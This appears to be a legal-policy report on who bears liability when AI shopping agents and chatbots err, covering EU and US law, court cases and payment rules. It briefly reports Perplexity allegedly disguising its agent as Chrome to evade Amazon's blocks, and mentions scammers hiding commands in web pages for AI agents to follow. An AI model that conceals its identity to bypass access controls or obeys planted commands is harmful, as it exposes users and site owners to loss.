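A German court has applied the distinction between hosting and speaking to AI-written text. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely connected two publishers with scams. According to Techdirt, the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction in 2026 and treated the summaries as Google's own content, partly because none of the linked sources made the connection. An AI agent's explanation of why it picked a policy could easily be wrong in the same way.

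The DSA may not matter much to the homeowner. Its exemptions protect services from liability for other people's illegal content, and a correctly described policy with a $250,000 limit is legal. The DSA also gives the homeowner no right to compensation for a bad choice. The Brussels think tank CERRE, in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, concludes that existing EU rules give little guidance on how consumers, agent providers and traders should share the loss when an AI agent buys the wrong product. It wants the EU to use the planned Digital Fairness Act to clarify this.

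### Checking the seller

The DSA is more helpful with fake sellers. Under Article 30, a marketplace must collect a trader's name, contact details, payment account and identification before letting it sell to consumers. The marketplace must make its best efforts to check that this information is reliable and complete, and must suspend traders who don't correct mistakes. Article 31 requires marketplaces to design their websites so that traders can give consumers the information the law requires. They must also randomly check whether products on sale are listed as illegal in official databases. Under Article 32, a marketplace that learns a trader sold something illegal must tell people who bought it in the previous six months who the trader was and how to seek compensation.

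These rules make marketplaces check sellers, as a good broker would. They apply to online platforms where consumers can buy from traders, but exempt most small companies. An AI agent that buys on a large marketplace therefore benefits from these checks. But if the agent pays on a fake insurer's own website, no marketplace has checked the seller, and the agent's provider probably isn't a marketplace itself. A provider that signed up sellers and displayed their offers would be much more likely to have these duties.

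### Sellers of defective products

Product liability developed so that a person injured by a dangerous product could recover from the company that sold it without proving the company was careless. US courts apply it to retailers as well as manufacturers, but they disagree about whether it applies to marketplaces.

*Bolger v. Amazon* (2020) concerned a replacement laptop battery that exploded and severely burned a California woman. She had bought it on Amazon from a Hong Kong company trading as "E-Life". The California Court of Appeal held that Amazon could be liable as if it were the seller, because it had stored the battery, taken the payment, shipped the battery in Amazon packaging and controlled the seller's contact with the customer. Section 230 did not protect Amazon, because the claim was about its part in the sale and not about the listing.

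The Texas Supreme Court decided the opposite in *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), after a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control that her mother had bought on Amazon. Amazon had stored and shipped that product too, but it was not the seller under Texas law because it had never owned the remote.

In Texas, an agent provider would seem to avoid liability as long as the user buys directly from the shop. In California, its position is less clear. Amazon had physically handled the battery in *Bolger*, which an AI agent's provider would not do. But in *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), another California appeals court let a woman sue Amazon over a hoverboard that the seller had shipped directly to her. The court emphasized Amazon's control over the transaction and its ability to pressure sellers to make products safer. A provider that only places orders on unrelated websites has much less of that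 control.

These cases concern dangerous goods that a platform helped to sell, but a user could also argue that the AI agent itself is the defective product. US courts have traditionally applied product liability to physical goods, and software is a difficult case. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, describes a 2025 Florida ruling that let a family sue Character.AI over a teenager's interactions with its chatbot. The court accepted that the app could be a product for claims about its design.

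In the insurance example, the homeowner would still lose. Under the economic loss rule, US product liability law generally compensates for injuries and damage to other property, but not for money lost because a product performed badly. The AI agent caused a $150,000 gap in the insurance, not the fire that burned down the house, so the loss it caused is purely financial.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

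Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame.

This helps the homeowner but doesn't create a new right to compensation. The provider could not defend itself by saying that its software chose the policy on its own, but it could still argue that it never owed the homeowner a duty to choose well. The law also applies to anyone who "used" AI, so if the agent had given the insurer false information about the house and the insurer sued, the homeowner could not use the autonomy defense either.

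### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly includes software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, so a commercially supplied AI agent should count as a product. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

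A person who sues under the directive must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts can consider its ability to keep learning after release. The manufacturer is the main defendant, but a company that makes a faulty component can also be liable. That could include the developer of a model that runs inside another company's AI agent. An online marketplace can also be liable if it appears to be the seller, under the same test as Article 6(3) of the DSA, and does not promptly identify a company responsible for the product.

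The directive also makes it easier to prove a case. A court can order the company to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. These rules could help someone find out whether an AI agent had chosen a product for the commission.

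But the directive covers only death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm; damage to property other than the product itself; and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. According to its preamble, "pure economic loss" does not trigger liability by itself. Financial losses, such as an injured person's lost wages, count only when they result from one of the covered kinds of damage.

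An AI agent could therefore create liability under the directive if it ordered the wrong medicine and made its user ill, or if it deleted a family's photographs. The directive would not cover an agent that bought a homeowner a policy that was $150,000 too small. The homeowner would have to sue under a contract or national negligence rules, and could not use the directive to get the agent's logs. Most broker mistakes cause purely financial losses, so the new directive does little to replace the broker's liability.

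### The case that ordinary law can cope

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI does not need a new liability system. Many legal scholars think it does, because nobody can fully predict or explain what AI does. Herbosch responds that AI is mostly like other products, and that courts have dealt with comparable uncertainty before. For example, they have found ways to decide medical malpractice cases, where it is often unclear whether a patient would have recovered with better treatment.

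Herbosch argues that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect, which in US law means that a product departs from its intended design. Companies are liable for manufacturing defects however careful they were, whereas proving a design defect, where the design itself is unsafe, usually requires comparing the product with safer alternatives. He also thinks the law may need adjusting for very complex systems, and for those that benefit people who don't pay for them. If a company bears the full cost of its AI's mistakes but receives only part of the benefit, it may offer too little of a useful technology.

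He also distinguishes between people who choose to use AI and people who have it used on them, such as a hospital patient who doesn't know AI was involved. The homeowner chose to use the AI agent and could have gone to a broker instead. But choice gives people little protection if they can't tell how good the agent is. The homeowner could not see how it compared policies.

The insurance example supports Herbosch on causation. The homeowner can show how much the wrong choice cost without knowing how the model works. It is also easy to foresee that an AI agent shopping for insurance will sometimes buy too little.

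Companies also blamed one another for faults before AI agents existed. Better Markets, an advocacy group, points out that joint liability already lets courts hold each company in a faulty product's supply chain responsible. This gives each company a reason to monitor the others. If a court applied the same approach to an AI agent, the homeowner would not have to work out whether the provider or the model developer had made the mistake.

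Whether the provider owed the homeowner anything for a purely financial loss is a harder question for Herbosch's view. Negligent insurance brokers are already liable for this kind of loss under ordinary law, so a court willing to treat the provider as a broker would not need a new legal theory for AI.

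## Court rulings and enforcement cases on automated intermediaries

Companies have tried to avoid responsibility for their computers' mistakes since at least the early 1970s, and courts have rarely let them. Most of those companies were using their own software to deal with outsiders. The user of an AI agent is in a different position because the software that made the mistake was supposed to be acting for the user.

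### An insurer and its computer

In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a driver's car insurance had lapsed before he struck and killed a pedestrian. He paid the premium after the accident, and State Farm's computer reinstated the policy from a date before the accident. State Farm asked a court to rule that it did not have to cover the accident, but lost, and the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision. The judges attributed the reinstatement to errors and oversights by State Farm's employees, and did not think it mattered that a machine had processed them. "If the computer does not think like a man," they wrote, "it is man's fault." The court awarded no damages, but State Farm had to honor the policy.

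In 1972, computers followed rules that an employee had written, so it was fairly easy to blame an employee for the result. An AI agent's choice is harder to trace to anyone's mistake. An insurer today would probably still lose, because it chose to let software issue its policies. But under the same principle, users are bound by the purchases their AI agents make.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

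*Quoine v B2C2* (2020) concerned trades on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. In April 2017, a fault cut off Quoine's systems from outside price data, and most of the usual offers disappeared. Quoine's software then began selling bitcoin belonging to two customers who had traded with borrowed money. The best remaining offers came from a program run by B2C2, a trading firm. The program had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, which was about 250 times the market price. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether.

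Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, because Quoine's terms made completed trades irreversible. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 must have known it. No one at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened.

The Singapore Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 on the contract claim by four to one. The majority based its decision on what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 if its program ran short of data, and the judges did not think he was trying to exploit anyone's mistake. Quoine therefore owed damages, to be assessed later. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades. He believed such a trader would have known at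 once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's approach depends on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same result. A programmer who sets a fallback price knows what it is, but nobody sets a language model's answer in advance. The developer, the provider and the user could also each count as the model's programmer. Mance's test would be easier to apply to an AI agent because a court would not have to decide which of them was the programmer.

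### An airline's chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. But the answer linked to a page where Air Canada stated that it did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for the discount, and Air Canada refused.

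In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles claims of up to C$5,000, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over information from its website chatbot. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which tribunal member Christopher Rivers called "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of it less than another. Air Canada also cited its contract terms but did not supply a copy of the relevant part. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

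Moffatt's argument could help the user of an AI agent. The airline owed a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer and reasonably relied on what its chatbot said. Someone who signs up for an AI agent is likewise a customer of its provider. If the agent told the homeowner in the insurance example that the policy covered rebuilding the house, the homeowner could argue that this was the provider's own careless statement. The argument is less useful if the agent bought the policy and said nothing about it. The case is also weak authority because the tribunal's decisions do not bind courts, even in British Columbia.

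### A robo-adviser and a "robot lawyer"

Two US regulators have acted against companies whose software was supposed to serve the customer, so these cases more closely resemble a dispute between a user and an agent provider.

Charles Schwab's robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, charged no advisory fee. It kept between 6% and roughly 30% of each client's money in cash, and Schwab's bank lent out that cash and kept most of the interest. A hypothetical client with $50,000 might have $5,000 in cash. If the bank earned two percentage points more on the cash than it paid the client, it would make $100 a year, the same as an advisory fee of 0.2%.

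In June 2022, three Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million to settle SEC charges over their robo-adviser, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC found that from 2015 to 2018 the companies had told clients that a disciplined investment method determined how much cash their portfolios held, although the companies' own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with lower returns for the same risk. The payment, to be distributed to affected clients, consisted of $52 million in profits and interest and a $135 million penalty.

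The violation lay in what the Schwab companies told clients. The robo-adviser worked as Schwab had designed it, and the SEC did not need to show that the software had malfunctioned. An AI agent that favored insurers paying its provider a commission would raise a similar problem. But the SEC had power over the Schwab companies because they were registered investment advisers, and many agent providers are not.

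DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online service that it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". The service offered to write legal documents and help people sue without hiring an attorney. In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused the company of deceiving its customers. According to the FTC, DoNotPay had never tested whether the service's output was as good as a human lawyer's and had not employed attorneys to check it. DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations. The final order, issued in early 2025, required it to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop comparing its service to a human professional without evidence.

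The FTC objected to the advertising, so it did not have to prove that any document had caused a customer to lose a lawsuit. That makes enforcement easier, but it also means the order does little for a customer who lost a large amount. A provider can comply by making more modest claims while its AI agent keeps giving the same advice.

Both cases ended in settlements, so no judge ruled on the regulators' arguments. The settlements show what the SEC and FTC were willing to pursue under existing law, but not whether customers could have won the same cases themselves.

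### A software vendor as its customers' legal agent

Many employers use software from Workday to sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through it, and the employers rejected him every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it was not his potential employer and only supplied software.

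In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California let most of the case proceed. US discrimination laws cover an employer's agents, and she held that Workday could be such an agent. The plaintiff, Mobley, alleged that employers had handed Workday the traditional job of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. Lin contrasted this with an employer setting up a spreadsheet to filter candidates, where the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the decision. She worried that treating software differently from human decision-makers would gut the discrimination laws. She dismissed a separate claim that Workday was an employment agency.

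Lin ruled only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could support a claim. She did not find that Workday had discriminated, and she awarded him no money. In May 2025 she allowed him to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim.

*Mobley* is the most helpful of these cases on whether an agent provider is more than a toolmaker. Judge Lin looked at the job that customers had delegated, and a provider whose AI agent chooses an insurance policy has taken over a traditional part of a broker's job. But she was interpreting statutes that expressly mention agents, and she did not have to decide what Workday owed the employers who used its software. The homeowner is like an employer whom that software had served poorly, while Mobley was on the other side of the transaction, like an insurer that receives an AI agent's application.

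### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first US appeals court decision on an AI shopping agent, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), is about access to a website. Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025 with an optional AI agent, the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith explains that when a user asks for something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next.

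Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that the company's AI products were not allowed in its store. The main dispute was about the "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Perplexity chose not to use one that identified the Assistant, which made the Assistant harder for Amazon to block. In a letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser". According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon also alleged that it had put up a technical barrier that August and that Perplexity had released an update within 24 hours to evade it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how the Assistant identified itself.

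Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The company said its employees' work on detecting and blocking Comet had cost far more than that.

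#### The first ruling

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the lawsuit continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered the accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", and in her view the user's permission was not enough. The Ninth Circuit put her order on hold about a week later, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

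Some precedent supported Chesney. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the users had agreed. The judges compared the company to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and is then thrown out of the bank. The friend's consent does not entitle that person to go back in.

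#### The appeal

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit canceled Chesney's order. Smith ruled that Perplexity probably had not accessed Amazon's computers, and he did not decide whether Amazon or its customers had the final say on permission.

Smith read "whoever" in the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" gains access, to mean a person or company. He considered the Assistant a tool, however advanced, so the court had to decide who was using it to enter Amazon's computers. He relied on a brief from EFF, the browser maker Mozilla and three other organizations, which described how Comet works. According to the brief, the browser on the user's computer requests pages from Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly. Smith concluded that the user accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

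Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers were directing it. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout, and said that software has no intent beyond what its user tells it to do. Smith did not fully adopt either argument. He accepted that Perplexity sent the Assistant instructions, but held that sending them was not the same as entering Amazon's computers.

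Because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, courts must resolve real ambiguities in it against liability. Smith added that if Perplexity were breaking in, its users might be guilty of helping, and he doubted that Congress meant to criminalize shopping with an AI agent.

Amazon also argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product, which would damage customers' opinion of its store. The court found this harm too abstract to justify the order and was unsure how much customers would blame the Assistant, given that they had chosen to use it.

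#### What the ruling leaves open

Smith limited the decision to the facts before him. He wrote that Perplexity might still be liable in other contexts, including tort claims (lawsuits over wrongs such as negligence), and that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools visit. An AI agent that runs a browser on its provider's servers has such a connection. The same purchase might therefore count as the user's access or the provider's, depending on whose computer runs the browser.

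That distinction makes some sense in a law about breaking into computers, but it would be a poor way to decide who pays for a bad purchase. A provider could avoid responsibility by moving part of its software onto the user's laptop, even if its servers still made all the same choices.

WSGR Data Advisor also says the court did not rule out a claim for trespass to chattels, meaning interference with someone's property. eBay used this claim successfully in 2000 against Bidder's Edge, an auction comparison site that was sending it about 100,000 automated requests a day. But the California Supreme Court later limited such claims to cases where the defendant damages a computer system or impairs how it works. An AI agent that visits a store about as often as a human shopper would rarely do either.

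Reactions to the ruling differed. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) had already called Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to AI agents. According to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, backed Amazon's request for a rehearing. It argued that Smith had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant and had created "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its AI agent's actions.

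#### The dispute since August

The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's request on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This could matter because Smith's reasoning depended on how those servers worked. As of December 2026, the case is unresolved and no court order bars Perplexity from Amazon.

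The ruling doesn't require Amazon to let AI agents in, either. In September Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users saw a message that an unauthorized AI agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could use passwords and payment methods without seeing them. Herrera reported in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (2026) that by November 25 the companies were discussing an end to the block, with advertising and search among the main issues.

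For now, a user's permission is therefore enough to keep Perplexity from being treated as a hacker in the western states, but it may not be enough under Amazon's contract with its customers. If it isn't, the user is the most obvious person to have broken the contract, and may not have known about the rule.

Amazon has a commercial interest in keeping out rival AI agents, since it has its own. But its demand that they identify themselves is reasonable, because identification would make a bad purchase easier to trace.

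### How far these cases help an injured user

Judges and regulators have repeatedly held businesses responsible for software they deployed. Neither State Farm nor Air Canada could blame someone else for the output of software it used to deal with customers. Quoine could not undo its customers' trades just because no person had approved the price. California's AB 316 already stops an agent provider from arguing that its software acted on its own, and these rulings suggest that courts elsewhere are unlikely to accept that argument either.

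The homeowner's difficulty is that two parties deployed the AI agent. The provider built the service and offered it to the public, and the homeowner gave it a task. When an outsider complains, a court can often just choose one of them, as the Ninth Circuit did when it decided that the user was the one visiting Amazon. When the user complains about the provider, treating the software as the user's tool does little to resolve the dispute, because a person can sue over a tool that someone else made or ran badly.

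None of these cases involved a user suing an agent provider over a bad purchase. Smith found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents like the Assistant. This may be partly because the agents are so new. Many bad purchases are also too small to justify a lawsuit, though a homeowner with a $150,000 shortfall would have a much stronger reason to sue.

The provider in that lawsuit would probably cite *Amazon v. Perplexity* and argue that its software only carried out the homeowner's wishes. The homeowner could persuasively reply that Smith was deciding who had entered Amazon's website, so it made no difference to him that Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant's actions there. A negligence claim would be about the instructions from the provider's servers, since they determined which policy the AI agent bought.

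## Contract terms and payment rules: who pays for a mistake today

After a bad purchase, most people will complain to the company that runs the AI agent or ask their bank for a refund, and few will sue. Whether they get their money back depends on the terms they accepted when they signed up and on payment law, and neither helps them much when the agent simply chose badly.

### What the AI companies promise

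In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as of April 19, 2026, along with some of the same companies' business terms. He sorted them into four postures toward the customer.

| Posture | What the terms do | Where Greenwood found it |
|---|---|---|
| Express disclaimer | Deny that the company is the customer's agent, partner or fiduciary | Business terms of OpenAI and xAI |
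| Implicit risk allocation | Leave agency unmentioned, but make customers bear the risk of relying on the product | Consumer terms of all four products |
| Silence | Neither deny agency nor shift much risk | None of the four |
| Express acceptance | Accept defined duties, such as loyalty, care or disclosure of conflicts | None of the four |

Anthropic's terms of service bar users from relying on Claude's outputs or actions "without independently confirming their accuracy" and hold users responsible for those actions. ChatGPT's users accept its output at their "sole risk". Google warns people not to rely on its services for financial advice. These warnings make sense for a chatbot but less sense for an AI agent that buys things, because a homeowner who independently checked every insurance policy would have little reason to use an agent.

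The terms also limit what the companies pay if something goes wrong. Anthropic's limit is $100 or the last six months' payments, whichever is greater. Google's is $200 or a year's fees, and xAI's is $100 or the amount the customer has paid. A user on a $20 monthly plan could recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from Google, if a court enforced the limits. Greenwood found that paying for a subscription did not change a company's basic legal duties to the user.

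Greenwood argues that terms like these block the most natural route to a fiduciary duty, an agency relationship. That seems too strong for the consumer products, because none of the four sets of consumer terms expressly denies agency. OpenAI's denial is in its business agreement. A homeowner could still argue that the provider acted as a broker, though the limit on damages might be the bigger obstacle.

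Companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firms' agents, a role that the AI companies avoid. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court held that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, can extend to an accountant who works as the lawyer's agent. Law firms therefore want suppliers to act as their confidential agents, follow their instructions and use client data only for the job. Greenwood concludes that AI companies could also accept limited duties. He has drafted a sample contract and tested it on a language model.

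The comparison shows that software companies can survive as legal agents. But the legal suppliers mainly promise to keep secrets and follow instructions, which they can largely control. Promising to choose the right insurance policy is riskier, and their example is weaker evidence of whether a company could afford to do that.

A smaller company that builds an AI agent on someone else's model can offer users more generous terms. It would then probably owe users more than it could recover from the model developer, so it would need good insurance or a lot of confidence in its software.

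### When customers connect their own AI agents

Stock trading platforms began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts in early 2026. Robinhood introduced its version in July, and *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) reports that at least 50,000 of Robinhood's roughly 14 million active users showed interest within a month. Customers can limit how much money an agent can access, require approval for each card purchase, and disconnect the agent at any time. But a Robinhood spokesperson told Adoni that customers are "solely responsible" for the design of their agents and for whatever the agents do.

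Robinhood has a better case for this position than an agent provider would, because it neither builds the agent nor gives it instructions. But the company behind the agent may take the same position. Nine of the ten major brokers and platforms that Adoni looked at allow Claude. In April, Claude's terms made users responsible for its actions and prohibited them from relying on it to buy or sell securities. A customer whose agent misunderstands an order could therefore have no claim against either company, despite having contracts with both.

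"Solely" may still be an overstatement. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer whom Adoni interviewed, says that "the AI did it" does not excuse a broker that failed to monitor trading properly. She expects responsibility to depend on who had control and who could have prevented the harm. She also thinks the first problem in many disputes will be working out what happened. Robinhood's support staff can help with that because they can see what the customer asked for and what the agent did.

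Some retailers have also added terms denying liability when a user's AI-driven purchase goes wrong, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026).

OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, lets the company's AI agents pay merchants. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, explains that the wallet's terms leave delivery and returns to the merchant and preserve the usual card protections. OpenAI takes no cut of the purchases for now, which removes one reason to steer users' purchases. The user must approve each purchase, which gives them a last chance to catch a mistake but makes the payment very hard to dispute later as unauthorized.

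### Credit cards

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who asks an AI agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. Whether a US bank must refund the shopper depends partly on the payment method.

Regulation Z, a federal rule, limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer finance, publishes the rule with official interpretations. According to the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, use is unauthorized only if all of these are true:

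- someone other than the cardholder used the card;
- that person had no actual, implied or apparent authority to use it;
- the cardholder received no benefit.

The shopper could meet the last condition by refusing the shirt, but the others are harder. If the AI agent is legally the shopper's tool, then arguably only the cardholder used the card. The shopper could answer that the provider used it. But under the official interpretation, a cardholder who gives a card to a relative or coworker to make purchases has to pay even if that person spends more than agreed, unless the cardholder had already told the card company to stop accepting that person's purchases.

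A shopper who had let the agent buy other things would probably lose on this ground. A shopper who had only let it search, and whose card was stored in a shop account, would have a better argument, because that shopper never gave anyone permission to buy. State law would determine whether the shop and the bank could reasonably have believed the agent had permission.

Cardholders can also dispute a charge when goods don't arrive or aren't what the seller agreed to supply. But a shop that sends exactly the shirt the AI agent ordered has done nothing wrong.

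### Debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers, looks more promising for the shopper because the test is only whether the person who started the payment had actual authority. An instruction not to buy should show that the person had none. But the definition of an unauthorized transfer in BankersOnline's *Part 1005* excludes payments by someone "who was furnished the access device" (a card, code or other means of getting into the account) by the consumer. This exception applies until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

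Giving an AI agent a debit card number or banking password could easily count as furnishing an access device. The shopper might argue that software is not a "person", but the bank could respond that the software's provider is one, or that the shopper made the payment using software.

The exception matters because Regulation E tightly limits what customers owe for payments that count as unauthorized, as *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) explains. Someone who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss owes at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500. It disappears only for transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first unauthorized one, if prompt notice would have prevented them. A bank cannot raise these limits by contract or because the customer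 was careless. A customer who writes a PIN on a debit card is therefore still protected if a thief uses it, but a customer who gives the card number to an AI agent may not be.

Who pays for a mistake can change when fraud is involved. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a consumer whom a scammer tricks into sharing account details has not furnished an access device. A person who gave a card number to a fake shopping agent should therefore get the money back. The outcome is less clear if a scammer hides commands on a web page and a genuine AI agent follows them, because the user willingly gave the details to an honest company but the scammer caused the payment. For credit cards, the official interpretation of Regulation Z covers transactions that someone initiates through fraud, which would help the user.

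An agent provider could also take on a bank's duties. The CFPB explains that under Regulation E, a company counts as a financial institution if it issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers. A provider that issued its own payment credentials might therefore have to investigate complaints and refund unauthorized payments. It would not have to refund an authorized payment for the wrong thing.

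### Europe and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's 2015 payment services directive, a payment is unauthorized if the payer did not agree to it. A bank cannot prove agreement just by showing that someone used the customer's credentials. The directive has no direct equivalent of the American exception for people who received the card from its owner, so the shirt buyer would have a better argument in Europe.

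But careless customers have less protection under European law. When a card or other means of payment is lost or stolen, customers normally bear at most €50 of an unauthorized payment, or £35 under the similar UK rules. They bear all of it if they were grossly negligent in protecting their credentials, and a bank might well argue that giving an AI agent a banking password was grossly negligent.

The directive offers a safer route through licensed companies called payment initiation services, which start payments from a customer's bank account. If a payment made through one of these services is unauthorized, the bank refunds the customer and can then recover the money from the service if the service was at fault. The service must carry professional liability insurance or a similar guarantee. An agent provider with this license would therefore have both a license and financial backing, as a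 human broker does, but these would protect customers only against faulty payments, not poor choices by the agent.

Other consumer laws may matter more in practice. Shoppers in the EU and UK can return most goods they buy online within 14 days without giving a reason, which would settle the dispute about the shirt. In the UK, Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes a credit card company liable for a seller's breach of contract or misrepresentation on items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. A claim can exceed the purchase price, but the seller must have done something wrong.

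### What a signed mandate records

In the shirt dispute, the shop has an order from the shopper's account, the payment company has a charge, and the agent provider has the instruction not to buy. Fortune points out that all three records may be accurate. But the shop saw only a valid digital token, which the shopper might have approved weeks earlier, and could not have known about the instruction.

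Google's Agent Payments Protocol is meant to close this gap with mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user has authorized. In the version Google announced in September 2025, an intent mandate covered purchases an agent made while the user was away, and could include a price limit, a deadline and a product description. A cart mandate recorded the user's approval of particular items at a particular price, and a payment mandate showed the bank or card network that an AI agent was involved. Other companies can use the cryptographic signatures to check who approved a mandate and whether anyone has changed it since.

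A shop that required a mandate could refuse to sell the shirt because the shopper never signed one. A mandate would also be good evidence against a provider that ignored a clear limit in it.

Mandates are much less useful when an AI agent stays within its limits but chooses badly. In Wagman's example, a family asks an agent for a vacation costing up to $5,000, and it books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The family authorized every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. A signed mandate can't prove that the agent understood the family or that nobody paid it to favor a particular hotel.

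The insurance example has the same problem. A mandate for "home insurance, up to $1,500 a year" would have allowed the $1,380 policy, which capped cover at $250,000. A mandate that also required at least $400,000 of cover would have let the insurer's software reject the order. But the homeowner was relying on the AI agent to work out that rebuilding would cost $400,000. If the agent put the wrong figure in the mandate and the homeowner signed it, the provider could use the mandate as evidence in its favor.

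Wagman, who also runs an AI company, wants mandates to record priorities and trade-offs, such as a rule against buying anything nonrefundable without asking. This would help with mistakes that the user can foresee.

### How banks and card networks handle disputes

Card networks have their own process for reversing payments, called a chargeback. The customer's bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank, and the merchant can contest it. The usual grounds are fraud, a processing error, or goods that never arrived or were not as described. A poor choice by the buyer's own AI agent doesn't fit any of these grounds well.

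Banks generally treat an AI agent's mistaken purchase as the customer's responsibility. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares it to giving someone a credit card and getting the wrong item. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports a similar warning from a group of banks that includes Bank of America, Capital One and ING. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may be unable to check a complaint because it can see what an agent spent but not necessarily what the customer authorized. A New York enforcement attorney on that panel said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

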